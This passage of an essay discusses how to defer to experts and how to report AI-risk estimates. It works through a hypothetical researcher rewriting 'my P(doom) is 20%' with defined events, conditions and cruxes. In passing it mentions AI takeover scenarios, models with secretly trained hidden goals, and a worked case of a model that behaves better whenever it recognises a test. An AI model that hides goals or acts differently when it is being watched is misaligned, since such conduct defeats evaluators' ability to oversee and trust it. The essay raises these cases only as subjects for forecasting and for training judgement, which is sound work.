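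Yudkowsky attacked modesty in the same year. He argued that it would force people to take God's existence seriously because so many others believe in it, and to give real weight to the possibility that they are as deluded as a patient in a psychiatric ward. He thought people should instead learn from experience who is reliable about what, and include themselves in the comparison. The economist Philip Trammell found neither consequence absurd. He also asked how Yudkowsky's advice could settle a disagreement when both sides believe they have already kept track of who is reliable.

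But Trammell also rejects the simplest form of modesty. Other people don't share a single opinion, so someone who defers to the majority has still taken a side. On AI risk, a modest person would arrive at very different estimates depending on whether they defer to the consensus of alignment researchers, superforecasters or the public.

Trammell also criticised a common excuse for ignoring sceptics, which is that they haven't studied the arguments. Some people give this as their reason for trusting Yudkowsky over Mark Zuckerberg on AI risk. But Zuckerberg presumably knows that Yudkowsky has studied the arguments for decades, and he still isn't worried. The more weight Yudkowsky's expertise deserves, the more surprising it is that Zuckerberg gives it so little, and this is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view. It may be weak evidence, since Zuckerberg runs a company that builds AI and has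 reasons not to look closely.

Trammell suggests finding out how the experts reached their view. In his example, half of a population starts with 33% credence in a claim and the other half with 50%. One member then researches the claim. She has a 10% chance of finding evidence that justifies adding 17 points, a 10% chance of finding evidence that justifies subtracting 17, and an 80% chance of finding nothing useful. She announces a credence of 50%. A stranger can't tell whether she started at 33% and found something or started at 50% and found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so he should raise his own credence by only about 2 points. A friend who knows that she started at 33% should raise his by the full 17.

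By this standard, Grace's concern about AI is better evidence than the concern of someone who found the idea obvious from the start. She was not convinced when another researcher urged her to work on AI risk in 2008, but she now calls the subject crucially important. A reader would still want to know how much of this change came from the arguments and how much from spending fifteen years among people who already accepted them.

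A commenter on Trammell's essay argued that nobody should act on a credence adjusted for other people's views, but the argument relies on averaging probabilities and payoffs separately when they are related. Suppose you think your plan has a 90% chance of working and would earn $1,000, while experts give it a 10% chance and expect it to earn $100. If you average the probabilities and the payoffs separately, you get a 50% chance of $550, worth $275. The better method is to average the value each side puts on the plan, $900 and $10, which gives $455. The plan is much more likely to work if you are right about it, so the expected payoff if it works is $910, not $550. Multiplying that payoff by the adjusted credence of 50% also gives $455.

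Many people in the field compromise by deferring to others when they act but reporting their own impression. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen's sequel, recommends that anyone who adjusts a probability for other people's opinions also share the unadjusted one. He also suggests separating the views you are willing to question from the actions you are willing to take. For example, someone could argue that embryo editing would be good if it were safe, and still refuse to work on it because most of society objects. This lets a group keep its members' independent evidence without requiring each member to act only on their own.

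The compromise is harder to follow than it sounds. Under Toby Ord's essay *Broad timelines*, one commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and said this was somewhat closer to their own view than to the one they held after deferring to others. They reported it this way to avoid cascades, but found the two views hard to separate because they had formed their opinions by talking to many people. Reporting impressions can also encourage exaggeration. An employee of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote that they partly deferred to worried experts "at a discount" and ended up near 5%. The employee noted that experts who expected this discount could state a higher number to move such readers closer to what the experts believed was true.

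### When the argument fails but the expert does not move

Suppose a reader raises her estimate from 5% to 14% because of an expert's estimate, then finds a flaw in the expert's argument. The expert listens to her objection but keeps his estimate. She should return to 5% only if she is sure that his estimate depended entirely on the argument she refuted.

She might think there was an even chance that it did. If it did, she now believes he would have given a high estimate equally often in both kinds of world, say 40% of the time. If he was relying on something else, her original 60% and 20% still apply. Averaging the two cases gives 50% and 30%, so the likelihood ratio is 5/3 and her credence is 8%.

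His refusal to change his estimate is also evidence. Suppose an expert who had relied on the argument would keep his estimate 40% of the time out of stubbornness, and one who had relied on something else would keep it 95% of the time. If he keeps his estimate, she should think it more likely that he relied on something else, and raise her credence from 8% to about 10%. If she thinks he would never change his mind about anything, his refusal is not evidence either way, and she should stay at 8%.

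Before using these numbers, she should check that her refutation works. People new to a subject often think they have refuted a specialist when they have misunderstood him. The best judge is someone who knows the subject and shares her conclusion, so if a specialist who puts the risk at 0.1% thinks her refutation fails, she should probably drop it.

If it holds up, she can ask the expert what his estimate depends on. He may be right to keep his estimate if, like Kulveit's adviser, he has relevant experience that his argument left out. But Benson-Tilsen describes similar behaviour in people who object to parents choosing their children's genes. They raise a concern, accept that it doesn't hold up, remain uncomfortable and then raise another. Benson-Tilsen can't tell in any particular case whether they have a sound intuition or are determined to object, but he often suspects that they have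 adopted other people's disapproval and feel unable to say so.

An expert may also have good reason to distrust an argument he can't answer. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers imagined giving Charlie Brown a computer-checked proof that Lucy won't pull the football away this time. Charlie Brown still shouldn't try to kick it, because she has pulled it away every time before. An expert on superintelligence has no such record to cite, so he should explain more fully why he distrusts the argument.

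If the expert says he is following someone else, Benson-Tilsen advises taking the refutation to that person. Until the reader gets an answer, she should count the two as one source. If the expert mentions experience, she can ask what it was and whether it ever showed him that he was wrong. If he can say nothing more, she might act on 10%. She might then tell anyone who asks that the arguments she has examined leave her at 5% and that the rest comes from one expert, whom she should name.

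## How to write down an expert judgement

An expert who says "20%" could also say whether the figure comes from an argument, from experience or from a colleague, so that readers don't have to guess. Several writers have proposed ways to do this, but they disagree about how much of a judgement a person should try to explain.

### Saying what each claim rests on

In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy starts from the premise that readers want to know how far an analysis should change their minds. He asks writers to open with their main conclusions and say which considerations mattered most. They should also say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

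Muehlhauser lists seventeen kinds of support for a claim, ranging from careful study of research the writer is qualified to assess to a vague impression from talking to people. A writer can name the kind of support in a few words. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser wrote that wrist sensors "supposedly (I haven't checked)" agree well with the standard laboratory measure of sleep. He also wrote that his guesses at the cost of some research came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. Journals rarely print such remarks, but a reader can use them to decide which claims need checking.

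He also recommends describing the order in which the work happened. For a report on which animals are conscious, he first chose probabilities by intuition, then asked himself what seemed to be influencing him, and only then filled in a table of factors. Readers who saw only the table would have assumed he had calculated the probabilities from it. Carlsmith's readers would have benefited from a similar note about his six premises.

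Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who checks the claims in non-fiction books on her blog, argues in *Epistemic Legibility* (2022) that being easy to argue with is a virtue separate from being right. Early in the covid pandemic, health authorities said the virus could not be airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns, but they gave no source for this limit. Someone eventually spent dozens of hours or more tracing it and concluded that it probably came from studies of tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most diseases. Critics could have found the mistake much sooner if the authorities had named their source.

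Van Nostrand accepts "gut feeling" and "someone I really trust told me so" as reasons, provided the writer labels them. She also asks writers to distinguish evidence from examples. A story is evidence if the writer would change her mind on learning that it was false, and otherwise it is only an example. An expert who cites the break-in at Hugging Face could ask whether she would lower her estimate if LeCun were right that bad engineering explains it. Van Nostrand used to link to the first article she found that agreed with her, but she stopped because she did not necessarily change her mind when someone discredited it.

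### Sharing a model or describing an intuition

Ben Pace's *A Sketch of Good Communication* (2018) describes what two people should do when their probabilities differ. In his example, one person gives human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving within 25 years and the other gives it 30%. They should first talk until each understands how the other sees the world. The first person turns out to expect funding and excitement to draw the very best researchers into the field. The second has reasons from neuroscience to think the problem is hard, but agrees that the best researchers make much bigger advances than average ones. After combining these two ideas, the second person expects human-level AI even sooner than the first does.

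No average of 30% and 60% would have given that answer. Pace recommends spending an hour or two sharing models before either person tries to change the other's mind. He thinks the worst response is to discard one's own model and adopt the expert's 60%, because someone who does this can no longer notice their own confusion.

Kulveit objected in the comments that some of what people know is not in a form they can share, and Pace later conceded that his first reply had missed the point. People often sum up many experiences in a single feeling and then forget the experiences. Pace gave the example of a libertarian who has repeatedly seen trust in a group go wrong and a Christian who has repeatedly seen it go well. Each may now have only a feeling about groups and be unable to say what produced it.

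In *Limits to Legibility*, Kulveit advises experts to describe how they formed an intuition instead of inventing reasons for it. In his example, an adviser who doubts a productivity system could admit that he can't explain his doubts, then mention the hundred people he has met and how similar feelings have been right more than half the time.

Saying that one's intuition has been right "more than half" the time is clearly better than citing weak studies, but the figure needs a comparison. If 70% of people get nothing from productivity systems, an adviser who always advised against them would be right 70% of the time without any insight. A writer who reports how often her intuition has been right should also report how often a simple rule would have been right.

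The difference between Kulveit's advice and norms like Muehlhauser's and Van Nostrand's is fairly small, though he presents his essay as pushback against them. Muehlhauser and Van Nostrand both let a writer say that a claim rests on intuition. Kulveit adds that the writer should say what trained that intuition and how well it has performed.

### Saying that a belief is borrowed

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that most of what people in the field said about when advanced AI would arrive came from the same ten or so people. Clarke suggested sentences for admitting this reliance on others, including one for people who have formed no view of their own and are unsure whose to adopt.

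Deference can be hard to notice. One commenter pointed out that people who hear a forecast with technical reasons attached may think the reasons convinced them, when in fact they trusted the speaker. Clarke admitted to doing this often. Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully* gives some warning signs, such as associating the idea with a particular person, being unable to recall the evidence for it, or feeling nervous about saying the opposite.

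Benson-Tilsen also suggests separating what you have added yourself from what you have taken from others. Someone who thinks alignment is hard might say that they haven't worked on the problem, but that all the experts whose writing makes sense to them believe it is hard. Their own contribution is the judgement about whose writing makes sense. They can also say what would make them stop trusting those experts, such as a visible error in an important argument, even if they can't say what would change their mind about alignment.

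Scott Alexander does much of this in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He says he mostly follows the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on when advanced AI will arrive. Where its members differ, he prefers Eli Lifland's later dates to Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because Kokotajlo's view seems to depend on an argument about computing power that Alexander can't entirely follow.

### Rewriting "my P(doom) is 20%"

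Suppose an alignment researcher called Ingrid has written only this:

> My P(doom) is 20%.

She starts by replacing "doom" with an event and a date.

> I think there is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2070, AI systems will have killed most people or permanently taken control of humanity's future.

A reader can now compare her figure with Carlsmith's, which covers a similar event by the same deadline, and can see that hers leaves out a human dictator who uses AI to stay in power. Such details can change the number a great deal. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lists figures Christiano gave in 2023, which include 22% for an AI takeover and 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Alexander gives his own P(doom) as 20%, meaning roughly the chance that AI eliminates humanity. If it doesn't, he sees a 30% chance that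 humanity permanently loses its potential in some other way. The two together come to about 44% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30).

Next, Ingrid says what she is assuming about how people will act.

> This is my estimate for the world as I expect it to go. I think there is a 25% chance that governments will enforce a slowdown of at least five years. I put the risk at 8% if they do and 24% if they do not.

The three figures are consistent, since 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 24 = 20. A reader who is sure no slowdown will happen can use 24%. But a legislator should not conclude that a slowdown would cut the risk by 16 points. As Alexander says of his own estimate, a pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer, for instance because progress is slow enough to leave time for a pause. If Ingrid thinks the slowdown itself accounts for only half the difference, she should say so.

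Then she separates her own view from other people's.

> Going by the arguments and evidence alone, I would say 35%. I lowered that to 20% because several people whose judgement I trust are below 5%. I follow the AI Futures Project on when advanced AI will arrive, and have not checked its model.

Someone combining several experts' views can now use the 35% without counting the sceptics twice. They can also see that Ingrid and Alexander are not independent sources on timing.

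The next addition is about resilience.

> Another month of reading would probably change my estimate by less than three percentage points. Events before 2030 could lower it to about 7% or raise it to about 30%.

A funder can now tell that paying Ingrid to study the question for another month would probably not be worth it, but asking her again in 2030 would be.

To show which events she has in mind, she adds two cruxes, both about the period up to the end of 2029.

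| Question | Chance of yes | Credence if yes | Credence if no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will outside testers, in at least nine of ten blind trials, find goals that a developer has secretly trained into a leading model? | 40% | 11% | 26% | 0.40 × 11 + 0.60 × 26 = 20% |
| Will a leading company let AI systems choose and run most of its AI experiments without human approval? | 70% | 23% | 13% | 0.70 × 23 + 0.30 × 13 = 20% |

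A reader can now predict how Ingrid will respond to some future news, and can notice if she responds differently. The reader can also replace Ingrid's probabilities with her own, as *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends doing with other people's models. If the reader accepts Ingrid's conditional credences but gives the testers an 80% chance of success, the average falls to 14%. Ingrid's credence would be 7% if both answers were reassuring and 30% if both were worrying, provided that each answer is separate evidence. A reader could not safely assume that they are separate if Ingrid had not given the combined figures.

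Ingrid should choose cruxes that would change her own credence, which may not be the subjects people discuss most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be strong cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Ingrid's two questions may therefore not change a sceptic's mind, but he can still learn from them what she thinks matters.

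Finally, she describes the part she can't explain.

> My estimate would be about 12% without my intuition that safety methods that work on today's models will fail on much stronger ones. I have tried 60 such methods on larger models and guessed beforehand whether each would still work. I was right 45 times, while always guessing "no" would have been right 36 times. None of the models was more capable than people.

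Anyone who thinks experience with today's models is no evidence about superintelligence can now use 12%. Someone who takes the intuition seriously can see that it has been more accurate than a simple rule, though only on a much easier question. A critic who refutes one of Ingrid's arguments will know not to expect her credence to drop to zero.

### What the longer version costs

Ingrid's original statement was four words, and the new one is about 300. Working out the numbers might take her an afternoon, and supporting them properly would take far longer. Muehlhauser's example of thoroughness is a 125-endnote review of one malaria charity by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he thinks most analysts should not go that far. Open Philanthropy used to publish a detailed account of most of its grants, but *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* explains that this is no longer the default.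 *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* argues that near-complete explanation suits GiveWell, which exists mainly to make recommendations to the public, but not a foundation whose main job is to give money away well.

An organisation could instead pay interviewers to elicit the numbers from Ingrid. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists cost among the limitations of such procedures, along with a shortage of experts who understand both AI and the area at risk. AI systems can do some of the work by suggesting possible cruxes, the task *CruxBench* (2026) was designed to study. The expert would then only have to supply the credences.

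Giving more numbers can also make a judgement look more precise than it is. A figure of 11% looks measured, but it is as much of a guess as the 20%. Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Ingrid could write "about 10%" and "about 25%" in the first row of her table. These average to 19%, which is close enough to the 20%. But rounding can also hide differences. Alexander thinks his figure is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it once he allows for one. He rounds both to 20% because people get annoyed at figures like 18%, and admits he may be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

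The pressure to rationalise is a more serious problem. An expert with a good intuition but no idea what would change her mind may feel she has to fill in the table anyway. She can easily adjust the numbers until they average to 20%, and nobody will know the cruxes are fake until a question resolves and her credence stays the same. Suggestions from an AI could make this worse, because she may easily accept a plausible crux that has never influenced her. If Ingrid doesn't know what would change her mind, she should say so instead of filling in the table.

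Writers who make themselves easy to argue with may also attract more criticism. Van Nostrand admits that she is much more likely to walk away from a vague argument than from a clear one, so clear writers face more of her objections. A researcher whom Benson-Tilsen had mentored made a similar complaint in a comment on his essay, that people who openly depart from the consensus have to defend their whole view from scratch, unlike those who go along with it. Ingrid may have to do the same if she publishes her 35% and her colleagues are all at 5%.

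Many people will never read the longer version. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates dramatically in 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that several newspapers later wrote as though it had been confident about that year, despite its repeated statements of uncertainty. Some also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group concedes that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

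Ingrid can't stop a newspaper from quoting a single sentence, but she can write a first sentence that makes sense alone, as her version with the event and the date does. She should also avoid giving only a lower bound, such as the ">10%" to which Carlsmith raised his estimate. A commenter on his earlier *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* argued that such bounds are easier to defend, but anchor readers to the lowest number and don't tell them what the writer really thinks.

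### Dialogues, worked cases and predictions

Even a clear essay covers only the questions its author thought of. In an edited dialogue, readers can watch an expert deal with someone else's questions, as Yudkowsky did with Ngo's. They can also see where a capable person gets stuck, provided the editor doesn't cut the confusing parts. But the expert is answering one person, and may spend hours on an objection most readers don't have. Muehlhauser recommends publishing transcripts or summaries of important conversations where possible, but warns that this is often too much work and that some experts will speak frankly only if they are anonymous.

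A worked case makes the reader practise. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes a method in which a panel of experts works through a difficult scenario, ranks the possible actions and explains the ranking. Trainees rank the same actions before they see the experts' answers and reasons. ShadowBox (2021), which sells the training, says it has shown that trainees come to think more like the experts.

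Ingrid could write a case about a company whose model behaves better whenever it recognises a test. The company might delay the release, release the model with closer monitoring, retrain it, or give the evidence to outside researchers. Readers would rank these options, then see Ingrid's ranking and what she noticed that they had missed. This would teach them better than an essay how she would judge a new case. It would not show that her judgement was right, and another expert might rank the options in reverse. A writer could also include a sceptic's ranking and reasons, so that readers learn to predict both.

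Lists of predictions take much less effort to read. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) worked with AI experts and skilled forecasters to look for questions that would be informative about AI risk. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) turns four of these questions into pairs. Forecasters give the chance that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, once assuming the answer to a question is yes and once assuming it is no. Ingrid could publish her two cruxes in the same form, with a date, so that she could not quietly change them later.

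A list can also show how an expert's view has changed. The AI Futures Project has published its members' past medians with the reasons for many of the changes. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 by January 2026. He attributes some changes to new results from the group's model. He writes that he has forgotten why he changed his median in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who expected AI sooner. These explanations let a reader give the mid-2024 change less weight than the others.

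Ingrid can test whichever form she chooses before she publishes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements on questions that nobody can score directly. On a smaller scale, Ingrid could give her draft to five people, describe a case it doesn't mention, and ask them what she would say about it. Those who guess wrong can tell her which sentence misled them.
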